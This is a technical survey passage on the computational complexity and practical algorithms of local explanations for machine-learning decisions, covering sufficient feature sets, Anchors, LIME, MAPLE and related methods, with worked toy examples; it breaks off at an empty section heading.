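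For a decision tree, counting is easy because every leaf accounts for a known share of the inputs. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) uses this to show that the question for trees is in NP, so it is no harder than finding the smallest set without exceptions. The paper left open whether the question is also NP-hard. Bassan and colleagues report that Arenas and colleagues later proved that finding even a minimal set is NP-hard for decision trees when the required precision is below 1 and all inputs are equally likely. Finding a smallest set is at least as hard, because every smallest set is minimal. Without exceptions, finding a minimal set takes polynomial time.

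Explanations of linear models are much easier to find if we accept a small error in the precision. In the points model, suppose again that the applicant has all four features and every combination is equally likely. Fixing high income alone gives a precision of 0.75, low debt and a guarantor each give 0.625, and long employment gives 0.5, which is the same order as their points. In general, replacing a fixed feature with one worth more points can't lower the precision, because the feature left to chance is then worth fewer points and its absence lowers the score less. The best set of each size therefore consists of the features worth the most points, and a program only needs to estimate the precision of each of these sets.

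Barceló and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can count the matching inputs of a linear model to any chosen relative accuracy. If the weights are small whole numbers, it can count them exactly by keeping a table of how many combinations give each total. Bassan and colleagues list *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) among the works that find exact explanations of single decisions intractable, and note that it uses estimates from random samples (Monte Carlo approximation). Random sampling can't reliably distinguish a precision of 0.9500 from one of 0.9499, so approximate methods need some tolerance around the threshold.

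### Why dropping features one at a time fails

Dropping features one at a time can fail when the required precision is below 1, as it did for the decision tree of Arenas and colleagues. This is because precision is not monotone, so fixing another feature can lower it. For example, consider a model with three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 on every input except (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0). We want to explain its output for (1,1,1).

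When no features are fixed, the model outputs 1 on five of the eight inputs, a precision of 0.625. Fixing one feature at 1 leaves four inputs, including two of the three exceptions, so the precision falls to 0.5. Fixing two features at 1 leaves (1,1,1) and one exception, so the precision is still 0.5. It reaches 1 only when all three features are fixed.

If the required precision is 0.6, the search therefore keeps all three features, although the empty set is precise enough. To be sure a set is minimal, a program may have to examine all its subsets, not just those with one feature fewer, and a set of 20 features has more than a million subsets.

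Searches that add features one at a time can fail too. Blanc and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two features holds and ignores all the others. Fixing both features gives a precision of 1, but fixing either one alone leaves it at 0.5, as does fixing any irrelevant feature. Since no single feature raises precision at first, a search that always adds the feature with the largest gain may add every irrelevant feature before it has both relevant ones. Blanc and colleagues point out that the greedy search in *Anchors* has this weakness, and that its extension, beam search, which keeps several candidate sets at once, fails on similar examples.

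### An algorithm with an average-case guarantee

Blanc and colleagues avoid the problem by using a different score to choose features. The noise sensitivity of a model is the probability that its label changes when we draw a random input and then redraw each feature with a small probability p. A feature's score is the average drop in noise sensitivity once the feature's value is known.

One example is the model that depends on exactly one of two features being present, with each feature redrawn with probability p = 0.2. A redrawn yes-or-no feature keeps its old value half the time, so each feature flips with probability 0.1. The label changes if exactly one of the two relevant features flips, so the noise sensitivity is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Fixing either relevant feature lowers it to 0.1, because only the other can then change the label. Each relevant feature therefore has a score of 0.08,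 and every irrelevant feature has a score of 0. The score identifies both relevant features even though neither improves precision alone.

To explain the decision on an input x, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start with no features fixed.
2. Estimate the score of every remaining feature by querying the model on random inputs that match the features fixed so far.
3. Fix the feature with the highest score at its value in x, and add it to the explanation.
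4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the explanation has k features.
5. Estimate its precision on fresh random inputs. Return the explanation if the precision is high enough, and otherwise report failure.

The algorithm in effect follows one path through a decision tree that imitates the model. Choosing the best feature at every node would produce the whole tree, which could have 2^k leaves and be far too large to build, but following one path takes only k steps. Explanations for different inputs are consistent with each other because they all come from the same tree.

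The guarantee depends on C(f), the average size of the smallest sufficient set over all inputs. Let ε be the allowed relevance error and δ the allowed failure rate. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of random inputs, the algorithm finds a set with relevance error at most ε whose size is polynomial in C(f), 1/ε and 1/δ, regardless of the total number of features. The proof uses a 2002 theorem by Smyth, which implies that if most inputs have small sufficient sets, some shallow decision tree matches the model on almost all inputs. An earlier result then shows that choosing features by noise sensitivity produces a tree that is not much deeper.

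This does not contradict the hardness results, because the algorithm may fail on some inputs and it compares the size of its explanation with an average for the model, not with the smallest set for that input. An unusual decision that one feature could explain may still get a long explanation.

The guarantee is also far too loose to be useful in practice. Following the exponents through the proof gives a size limit proportional to C(f)^6 / (ε^30 δ^27). For C(f) = 2 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is more than 10^58 before constant factors. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, as it does in the two-feature example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The proof also requires yes-or-no features and equally likely inputs, because it relies on an earlier analysis that assumes both. Blanc and colleagues think neither restriction is inherently necessary.

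### Models with few rules

Another way to handle a hard problem is to find a quantity that is small in practice and an algorithm whose running time grows very quickly only with that quantity. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the size of the input, k is the small quantity, f is a function that can grow very quickly, and c is a constant that does not depend on k.

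If k is the size of the explanation, a program can try every set of at most k features for a decision tree in roughly n^k steps. For sets of up to five features, that takes several hundred thousand quick checks when there are 40 features to choose from, and more than 8 trillion when there are 1,000. Ordyniak and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper that finding a smallest sufficient set for a tree is W[1]-hard in this parameter, so it is unlikely that any algorithm can remove k from the exponent.

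The number of leaves with the rarer label is a better parameter. A tree might have hundreds of leaves for approval but only three for refusal. The 2025 paper gives fixed-parameter algorithms for finding sufficient sets in trees where this number is small, and in votes of a few such trees. For a collection or ordered list of if-then rules, the corresponding parameter is the number of rules.

*Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, 2026) extends these results for single trees, rule collections and rule lists to a required precision below 1, with yes-or-no features and equally likely inputs. Each refusal leaf requires certain features to be present and others to be absent. Two features are interchangeable if they occur in the same way in every such leaf's conditions. With k leaves there are at most 3^k types of feature, because each leaf can require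 a feature to be present, require it to be absent, or not depend on it. The algorithm then needs to consider only sets that include nearly all or nearly none of the features of each type, so the number of candidates depends only on k.

That number can still be enormous, because the bound on the running time contains the factor 4^(3^k), which is 262,144 for two leaves and about 1.8 × 10^16 for three. So the result shows where the difficulty lies but does not yet give a practical method. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider ask whether the running time could be reduced to a single exponential.

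### Explaining the whole model instead of one decision

Bassan and colleagues found that much of the difficulty disappears if the explanation concerns the model as a whole. Instead of the precision for one input x, they average the precision over all inputs:

v(S) = average over x of P( f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ).

A set with a high value contains features that usually determine the model's decisions once their values are known. For the model with three exceptions, precision and its average behave very differently:

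| Features fixed | Precision for (1,1,1) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.53125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The average never falls when a feature is added. Take all inputs that agree on S, and let p be the share with label 1. Two of them chosen at random have the same label with probability p² + (1 − p)². Adding another feature to S splits the group in two, and the average of this expression over the two parts, weighted by size, can't be lower than its value for the whole group. One part may be more mixed than the whole group, as happens around (1,1,1), but the other is then less mixed by enough to keep the average from falling.

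The increases in the last column also grow, from 0.03125 to 0.0625 and then 0.375. A function is supermodular if adding a feature to a larger set always raises the function's value at least as much as adding it to a smaller one. Bassan and colleagues prove that the average is supermodular when the features are independent. Some features affect the decision only in combination, so the last member of a combination adds more than the first.

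For contrastive reasons, the value of S is the probability that the label changes when the features in S vary and the others stay fixed. This equals one minus the value of the remaining features as a sufficient set. For the model with three exceptions, the average value is 0.375 when one feature varies, 0.4375 when two vary and 0.46875 when three vary. Each additional feature raises the average by less than the one before, which makes the function submodular.

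| Explanation | Monotone | With independent features | Minimal set for a neural network, using a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| sufficient, one decision | no | neither | NP-hard |
| contrastive, one decision | no | neither | NP-hard |
| sufficient, whole model | yes | supermodular | polynomial time |
| contrastive, whole model | yes | submodular | polynomial time |

The last column takes the reference distribution from a fixed dataset, so a program can calculate the average by comparing rows. Because the average is monotone, dropping features one at a time now works for any required value. With 40 features, the search needs at most 820 evaluations. The result holds for any model that labels an input in polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues' pseudocode would stop too early, because it drops a feature only if every remaining feature is removable. Their written description gives the correct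 condition, that at least one remaining feature is removable.

Supermodularity and submodularity help with finding a small set, not just a minimal one. For contrastive reasons, repeatedly adding the most useful feature gives a set whose size is within a certain factor of the smallest possible, and this factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of rows. For sufficient sets, the bound has an additional term, which can become large when features matter mainly in combination. Both guarantees assume independent features, but features in real datasets are rarely independent. Income and debt, for example, are usually related. For single decisions, Bassan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest unless P = NP.

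If the reference distribution is a dataset in which every row has a different exact income, each row matches only itself. Income alone then has the highest possible value of 1, even if the model ignores it. Numerical features therefore need to be grouped into ranges first.

Explaining the whole model is also a different task from explaining one decision. An auditor may want to know which features usually determine the model's decisions, but the applicant wants to know what determined hers, and finding that explanation remains hard. In the loan model with all combinations equally likely, {A, B} guarantees approval for our applicant, but its average value is only about 0.72, because knowing that somebody lacks high income or low debt isn't enough to determine the model's decision.

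### What hardness means for trained models

A hardness theorem means that no fast algorithm succeeds on every model and input of a certain kind. The proofs construct special cases, such as neural networks that imitate logic circuits. Training may never produce such networks, or trained models may be easy to explain for reasons nobody has identified. Barceló and colleagues name the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work and call for an analysis of which properties make a model hard to explain in practice. The spam e-mail results in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* show that useful explanations of decision trees can be computed even though the general problem is hard.

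The theorems imply that, if P ≠ NP, a search method that always finishes quickly must sometimes miss the smallest set for a neural network or a decision tree. A long explanation from such a method is therefore weak evidence that the decision has no short one.

Computational difficulty is also a poor guide to which models people can understand. By the ranking argument, the smallest sufficient set of a linear model is easy to find even if it contains thousands of features. Which kind of model is easier also depends on the task. Linear models are easier than decision trees for finding the smallest sufficient set, but harder for counting matching inputs exactly.

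A program can sometimes prove that its explanation of an individual decision is the smallest. It must show that every smaller set is insufficient, which took only a few checks for the loan model. The theorems don't rule out such a proof for a particular decision of a large trained model, but they don't guarantee that a search for one will finish in a reasonable time.

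## Rules found by sampling the model

No known method finds the smallest explanation quickly for every model, so most practical searches rely on estimates. They run the model on random inputs and look for a short rule that fits the labels it returns. The best-known search of this kind is Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018. Most later methods are modifications of it or alternatives to it.

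### How the Anchors search works

An anchor is a rule that matches the input and has a precision of at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Its conditions all come from the input. They are words in a text, patches of an image, or a loan applicant's values or the ranges those values fall in.

The search estimates a rule's precision from random inputs that match the rule. For a text, the 2018 version keeps the words in the rule and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For tabular data, it keeps the rule's conditions and samples the rest of the row from a validation dataset. For an image, it keeps the chosen patches and lays another picture over the rest.

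Estimates can be wrong, so Ribeiro and colleagues require only that

P( precision(S) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

with δ = 0.05. Among the rules that pass, they want the one with the largest coverage. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with the empty rule, which matches every input.
2. Extend each rule kept so far by one condition, in every possible way. Discard any extension whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor found so far.
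3. Estimate the precision of the remaining candidates and keep the ten that appear most precise.
4. If it is unclear whether one of these reaches 0.95, sample more inputs until it is clear. Record any anchor with a larger coverage than the best so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no candidates remain, and return the best anchor.

This is a beam search because it keeps ten rules, whereas a greedy search keeps only one. Discarding rules in step 2 is safe because adding a condition to a rule can never increase its coverage.

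Step 3 uses most of the queries. Sampling every candidate equally would waste many samples on clearly bad rules, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each random input is a pull that wins if the model gives it the same label as the original input.

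The search uses a bandit algorithm called KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval for each candidate rule's precision. To find the single best rule, it repeatedly samples from the candidate with the highest estimated precision and from the rival with the highest upper limit. Suppose the leader's interval runs from 0.76 to 0.84 and the rival's from 0.70 to 0.85. The rival can be better by at most 0.09, which is within the tolerance of 0.1, so sampling stops. A candidate with an upper limit of 0.5 gets no further samples. The version that selects ten rules works similarly.

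The loan model approves an applicant if A and B hold or if C and D hold. For the applicant with all four features, each single condition has a precision of 0.625, and the beam is wide enough to keep all four. Of the six pairs, {A, B} and {C, D} have a precision of 1 and the others have 0.75. The two pairs with precision 1 both have a coverage of 1/4, so the search records one of them. Every rule with three conditions has a coverage of 1/8, so step 2 discards them all and the search ends.

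### The results from 2018

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on data about incomes, re-arrests after prison and Lending Club loans. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. They then applied each explanation to test inputs that the search had not used.

For comparison, they applied LIME's weighted sums to every test input. They also tried using each sum only where it gave a probability above a threshold, which they tuned on the test data until the precision matched that of Anchors. All figures are averages in per cent.

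| Data and model | Precision, Anchors | Precision, LIME on every input | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, LIME with tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, logistic | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Re-arrest, network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
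| Loans, logistic | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Anchors was more precise than LIME in all nine cases, although its average precision fell slightly below 95 per cent in two of them. It had higher coverage than the tuned sums in only four cases. Users could not do this tuning in practice, because it requires the model's outputs on the test inputs.

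Each anchor also tended to cover few inputs. For the neural network that predicted re-arrest, the average anchor applied to about one person in ninety. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore select a group of anchors that together cover as many inputs as possible. For the boosted trees on the same data, ten selected anchors covered about half of the inputs. In a small user study, anchors helped people predict the models' outputs.

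### When the rule keeps growing

Anchors solves the fixed-strength version of the search problem, so it doesn't limit a rule's length. The complete input always has precision 1, so the search can add conditions until a rule meets the required precision. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man to whom a model assigns a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his record alters the prediction, and his anchor has nine conditions, including his age range, race, sex, marital status and occupation. They concede that this anchor shows little except that he is near the model's decision boundary, and suggest that a weighted sum may be more informative in such cases.

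A long anchor may be the best one available for this man, but the search can also return a long rule when a short one exists. This happens with the model from Blanc and colleagues that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features holds. No single condition raises the precision, so a greedy search adds conditions arbitrarily until it picks one of the two relevant features. It then adds the other and stops.

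With 40 features and ties broken at random, the greedy search returns about 15 conditions on average and all 40 in the worst case. A beam of ten does better. It has a 44 per cent chance of keeping a relevant feature in the first round, which lets it find the pair in the second. But it would usually miss the short rule for a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of three particular features hold. Fixing two of these features still leaves the precision at 0.5. Only 3 of the 780 possible pairs lead to the right rule in the next round, and the beam has a less than 4 per cent chance of keeping any of them.

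Neither search ever removes a condition. In both examples, a final pass that tried to drop each condition in turn would leave only the relevant features. This would not work in every case, because precision can fall and rise again as conditions are removed, but it would need far fewer queries than the search.

### What Anchors selects for simple text classifiers

The models in these examples are extreme. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) analysed how the official Anchors program for text, as it stood in February 2023, behaves with more ordinary ones. Unlike the method described in 2018, the program by default replaces each word outside the rule with a meaningless placeholder with probability 1/2, and it selects the shortest rule instead of the one with the largest coverage.

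To separate the effects of these settings from those of the beam search, Lopardo and colleagues studied an exhaustive version that considers every set of words in the text. It keeps the sets with a precision of at least 0.95, then the shortest of those, then the most precise of the shortest. If several remain, it picks one at random. The classifiers they studied represent a text by multiplying how often each word occurs by a weight that is higher for rarer words.

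The exhaustive version never selects a word that the classifier ignores, but the official program sometimes does because it uses estimated precisions and an approximate search.

An anchor can also omit a word that the classifier needs. Suppose a model calls a review favourable only if it contains both "very" and "good". If each word occurs once, the shortest anchor contains both. If "very" occurs five times, the random replacements remove all five with a probability of 1/32. The rule {good} then has a precision of 31/32, or about 0.97, which is high enough to pass, so the explanation leaves out "very". With four occurrences, the precision would be 15/16, or about 0.94, which is too low. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official program 100 times on each kind of review and found that the word usually disappeared as predicted.

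The rule {good} would mislead a reader, because the model rejects every review that contains "good" but not "very". The rule has high precision because nearly every text in the reference distribution still contains "very". The exhaustive search gives the same misleading result, so a better search would not help, but different random inputs or a higher threshold could.

For linear classifiers, the selection is more reassuring because it includes only words that favour the decision. Lopardo and colleagues rank words by their coefficient multiplied by their rarity weight. Using an approximation to the precision, they prove that the exhaustive search takes words from the top of this ranking until the rule passes.

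They then checked how closely the official program follows this ranking, using logistic models trained on three sets of reviews. They compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two lists. This overlap averaged 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp reviews and 0.32 for IMDB film reviews. It rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 when they included only decisions to which the model gave a probability below 0.75.

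The overlap is lower for confident decisions because many short rules pass. A strongly favourable review stays favourable after losing half its words, so almost any word can serve as an anchor. The official program chooses among the shortest rules largely at random instead of looking for the most precise one. A one-word anchor for a confident decision is therefore weak evidence that this word mattered more than the others. Running the search several times would show how arbitrary the choice was.

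Lopardo and colleagues got similar results for neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers when they replaced the coefficients with gradients. The average overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 over all favourable decisions, and from 0.68 to 0.83 for those with a probability below 0.75. Anyone who can compute the gradients could therefore get similar words without sampling.

### Limiting the size with constraint programming

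One way to stop rules from growing is to limit their length in advance. In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) draw a set of random inputs, label them with the model, and give them to a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best solution under stated restrictions. The solver looks for a rule with at most k conditions and can rule out whole groups of candidates at once.

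The solver minimises the rule's disagreement with the model over the whole sample. An input counts as an error if it matches the rule but has a different label from the explained input, or if it doesn't match but has the same label. The solver therefore maximises the fidelity of the surrogate "approve exactly if the rule matches", although the goal is high precision.

To connect the two measures, Koriche and colleagues give a bound on the relevance error averaged over the inputs to be explained. With probability at least 1 − δ, they claim, this average exceeds the lowest possible disagreement by at most ε, provided the sample contains at least

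m = (2/ε²) × (k ln d + ln(2/δ))

inputs, where d is the number of features. For 60 features, five conditions and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 19,300 inputs. With 1,000 inputs, ε would be 0.22.

However, the proof has a gap. It averages over inputs as if they all shared one rule, but the solver fits a new rule to each. For example, suppose a model with three features approves only if all three hold, and each rule can have at most one condition. For each of the seven refused combinations, the best rule has no conditions and always predicts refusal. Its disagreement and relevance error are both 1/8. For the approved combination, the best rule has one condition, a disagreement of 3/8 and a relevance error of 3/4. Across all eight combinations, the average relevance error is about 0.20, above the average disagreement of 0.16, even with a perfect solver and unlimited samples. Koriche and colleagues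 warn that the bound does not hold for every input.

Their experiments covered neural networks trained on 25 tabular datasets. With five conditions, the average relevance error was below 0.2 on 20 datasets and below 0.1 on nine of those. It was 0.02 on the iris flower data but 0.66 on data about primary tumours, where five conditions were far too few or the solver failed to find the right ones. On 16 datasets, the solver ran for an average of about 60 seconds, which was the time limit, so it usually returned the best rule it had found without proving it optimal.

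A simplified version ignores errors on non-matching inputs. It reached similar precision within seconds on 11 datasets, but on two others its rules sometimes became less precise as the size limit rose, possibly because the samples were small. If all combinations of yes-or-no features are equally likely, a rule with seven conditions matches only about eight of 1,000 inputs, so it can appear perfect by luck.

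Anchors took less than a second, but its errors, from 0.28 to 0.97, were larger than the full version's on every dataset. An error of 0.97 means almost every input matching the rule had a different label from the one being explained. Koriche and colleagues attribute the worst results to Anchors rules that predict a different label from the model's. The 2018 definition does not allow such rules, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

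Koriche and colleagues split each attribute into three ranges, turned the ranges into yes-or-no features, and drew every combination with equal probability, so a test input could put a person in two age ranges at once, or in none. The results show that the solver finds short rules for this reference distribution, but they are weaker evidence about realistic applicants.

### Explanations that are exact for a sample

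Another approach uses no estimates and instead requires a rule to have no exceptions in a fixed sample of rows. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) looks for a minimal set of features that gives such a rule. Its explanations are rigorous in the sense that provably no row in the sample contradicts them, but the model may still give a different label to a matching input outside the sample.

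The algorithm compares the input being explained with each row that has a different label and lists the features in which the two differ. An explanation must contain at least one feature from each list, since otherwise it would also match that row. The algorithm starts with all features and tries to drop each one in turn, keeping a feature only if dropping it would leave the explanation with no feature from one of the lists.

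For the loan applicant with all four features, suppose the sample contains three refused applicants: one with only a guarantor, one with only long employment, and one with none of the features. The lists of features on which they differ from our applicant are {A, B, D}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D}. If the algorithm tries to drop features in alphabetical order, it drops A and B and returns {C, D}, which is sufficient for the model. In reverse order, it returns {A}. High income (A) separates our applicant from everyone refused in the sample, but over all 16 combinations {A} has a precision of only 0.625. Adding a refused applicant with high income to the sample would rule out {A}.

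Adding rows can only rule out explanations that previously passed, so a larger sample gives a stricter test. The number of rows that match the rule matters most. A rule with a coverage of 1 per cent matches about ten rows in a sample of 1,000. If its true precision were 0.8, all ten would still agree about 11 per cent of the time. The search makes a chance pass more likely because it considers many sets of features and returns one that passes.

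Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that the time to find one minimal explanation grows in proportion to the number of rows times the number of features. Finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard because it is a set cover problem, so they use a solver for it. They tested both searches on 30 datasets with 1,000 to over a million rows and 10 to 250 features. The slowest search took 71 seconds for a minimal explanation and 67 seconds for a smallest one. These times exclude a preparatory step that removes redundant lists, which took more than 250 seconds on seven datasets and almost nine hours on one. The basic algorithm does not need this step.

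The experiments used the labels already in the datasets and did not query any model. They show that the algorithms can handle large tables, but they don't measure how precisely the explanations predict a model's decisions, and they report no rule lengths.

*Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports the missing explanation lengths. Its method, CovAXp, first tries the features that appear in the most lists, with a small bonus for features whose values also occur in rows with the same label. On 35 datasets, its explanations averaged 2.48 conditions, compared with 2.36 for the smallest possible, and took less than a second to find. No row with a different label matched any explanation, because the method constructs them that way. Users can also allow some exceptions to get a shorter rule.

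In an example with nine rows and five features, A to E, the methods return different conditions for the same input. The 2025 algorithm returns four, {A, B, C, E}, none of which it can drop. The smallest set is {A, C, D}. Anchors, applied to a random forest trained on these rows, returns {A, B, E}, which also matches a row with the other label. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues point out that Anchors generates its own random inputs, so its rules are not guaranteed to fit the original rows.

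### Reusing earlier rules

When the model is a large language model, the main obstacle is having to query it thousands of times. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reduces the number of queries by storing rules from earlier searches. It stores general rules, whose precision must reach 0.8 but need not reach 0.95, because they are more likely to be useful for other inputs.

When a new input resembles an earlier one, the method replaces each condition in the stored rule with the most similar feature of the new input. For example, if the stored rule for a film review contains "best" and the new text, about a helpful person, contains "nice", the method replaces "best" with "nice". It then removes conditions that contribute little and adds conditions as Anchors does until the precision reaches 0.95. If no earlier input is similar enough, it runs the ordinary search and stores an intermediate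 rule.

| Task and model | Anchors, seconds per explanation | MAnchors, seconds per explanation | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, random forest | 8.51 | 4.02 | 54% |
| Income, neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 51% |
| Income, boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.10 | 46% |
| Film reviews, random forest | 32.10 | 18.92 | 32% |
| Film reviews, Llama 3 (8B) | 513.06 | 58.70 | 87% |
| Images, YOLOv8 | 61.34 | 31.91 | 47% |

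The time saved is largest for Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, where the average fell from over eight minutes to about one. But the rules became longer. For Llama 3, their average length rose by 24 per cent, from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions, while coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues had chosen their settings to maximise speed while keeping the average change in length below 25 per cent, so this increase is close to the limit. They attribute it to stored rules that fit the new input poorly, which the search must then correct by adding conditions.

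The method aims for the same precision as Anchors, and its guarantee concerns the model's behaviour on random inputs near the one being explained. Like the original guarantee, it is statistical, and it is stronger when δ is smaller. Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6, so by their own definition a rule needs to reach the required precision with a probability of only 0.4, compared with 0.95 in the 2018 experiments. The precisions they measured were nearly identical to those of Anchors under the same settings, but a dependable threshold would require a smaller δ and more queries.

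## Short weighted sums fitted around one decision

Rules work better for models that output a label than for models that output a number, such as an interest rate. A short weighted sum can explain either kind of output. To find one, a search draws random variants of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a sum with few terms to those outputs.

### LIME

Most methods of this kind descend from LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. It works as follows:

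1. Describe the input by yes-or-no features that a person can understand, such as which words a text contains or which patches an image contains.
2. Create random variants by removing some of the words or greying out some of the patches.
3. Run the model on each variant and record its output, such as the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each variant an importance that shrinks with its distance from the original.
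5. Select K features and fit a weight to each.

For a model f, an input x and a weighted sum g, LIME tries to minimise

the sum over all variants z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / h²),

among sums with at most K non-zero weights. D is a distance and h sets the width of the neighbourhood. A variant at distance h has an importance of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has 0.02.

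Several parts of this procedure are heuristic. No theorem determines which distance or width to use, and changing the width can change the explanation. Finding the best K features is intractable, so LIME selects features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then refits the weights of the features that remain. The resulting sum may not be the best one of that size.

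Because LIME's variants are random, its result depends partly on chance. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this sampling noise because distant variants get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Bora et al. (2025), in *BELIEF*, reported that a modified version of LIME had significantly better consistency and fidelity than the original.

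Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models when they already knew which words each model used. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one product review, then had LIME pick ten words. On average, LIME found over 90 per cent of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant features of simple models, though it could pick enough words to include them all. A method that removed the most influential words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often leaves the prediction unchanged.

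LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain one by the image network Inception. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that LIME can't handle. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches explains why. And if the model's output is far from linear even near the input, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well.

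### MAPLE

MAPLE, from *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018), uses the model's behaviour instead of a fixed distance to choose the neighbourhood. It trains a random forest to imitate the model, and counts a training row as close to the input if many of the trees put both in the same leaf. It then ranks the features by how useful they are for the first split in each tree, and fits a weighted sum of the top-ranked features to the close rows.

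The method picks the number of features that predicts best on held-out data, so a user cannot cap the length. On one dataset about communities, the sums used 54 of the 103 features on average.

A weighted sum fitted around one input can miss a threshold further away. If a model's output jumps at an income of 50,000 and is flat elsewhere, a sum fitted around 80,000 gives income a weight of zero, as if it didn't matter. The rows that MAPLE treats as close to the input then all lie on one side of the threshold, which is a warning sign. Plumb and colleagues recommend checking for such lopsided neighbourhoods before trusting a zero weight.

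They also compared MAPLE with LIME at predicting a model's output on slightly altered inputs. MAPLE was more accurate on seven of eight datasets. When they widened the neighbourhood, MAPLE was significantly better on four datasets and LIME was significantly better on the three with the most features. They didn't limit the length of MAPLE's explanations, so the comparison doesn't show which method gives the better short explanation.

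### Sums that must match the model's output

Neither method guarantees that the sum equals the model's output for the input it explains. *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2025) requires this equality for models that output numbers. Koriche and colleagues extended the approach to classifiers in 2026.

They code every feature as +1 or −1 and scale the model's output to lie between −1 and +1. For a classifier, +1 and −1 are the two labels. An explanation is a list of weights w that meets two conditions:

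- **Size limit.** At most k weights are non-zero. A constant term is allowed, but it counts towards k.
- **Anchoring.** The total w·x = w_1 x_1 + ... + w_d x_d equals f(x).

Despite the name, anchoring has nothing to do with the rules that the Anchors method finds.

A random input z matches the explanation if its total is the same as that of x. The two errors are then

relevance error = average of (f(z) − f(x))² / 4 over the random inputs that match,

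fidelity error = average of (w·z − f(z))² / 4 over all random inputs.

For a classifier, the first formula gives the share of matching inputs with a different label, which is one minus the precision.

The loan model approves an application if A and B hold or if C and D hold. One applicant has all four features. A sum that gives A and B a weight of 1/2 each has a total of 1 for her, which equals the code for approval, so the sum is anchored. Only applicants with both A and B have the same total, and the model approves them all, so the relevance error is 0.

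The fidelity error is larger because it includes everyone else. Of the 16 combinations, eight have exactly one of A and B. Their total is 0, so each has an error of 1/4 whatever its label. Four have neither A nor B, and their total is −1. The model approves one of these four because it has both C and D, which gives an error of 1. The fidelity error is therefore (8 × 1/4 + 1) / 16, or 0.1875.

In the reference distribution, each feature independently keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), where σ sets how local the explanation is. At σ = 0, each feature changes half the time, so all inputs are equally likely. The chance of a change falls to 27 per cent at σ = 1 and to 5 per cent at σ = 3.

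### Why the search is hard

Finding the sum with the lowest relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Wäldchen and colleagues had proved the same hardness for feature sets, but Koriche and colleagues could not simply reuse that proof, because a sum can match more inputs than a set does. For example, if two features have equal weights and the input has +1 for one and −1 for the other, their weighted total is 0. Reversing both values also gives 0, so the reversed input matches the sum even though it differs from the original on both features.

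The proof divides the inputs that match a sum into groups, each with fixed values for the features in the sum. At least one group has a relevance error no higher than the average over all groups. But that group may not contain the original input, so it may not correspond to an ordinary feature set.

To get around this, the proof builds networks that replace certain variables with the parity of k + 1 new ones (whether an odd number of them are true). Knowing k of the new variables reveals nothing about the parity, so using them does not improve an explanation with at most k terms. In these networks, if any group is precise enough, then some group containing the original input is too. A fast method for finding sums would therefore also solve the hard problem for feature sets.

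### From fidelity to precision

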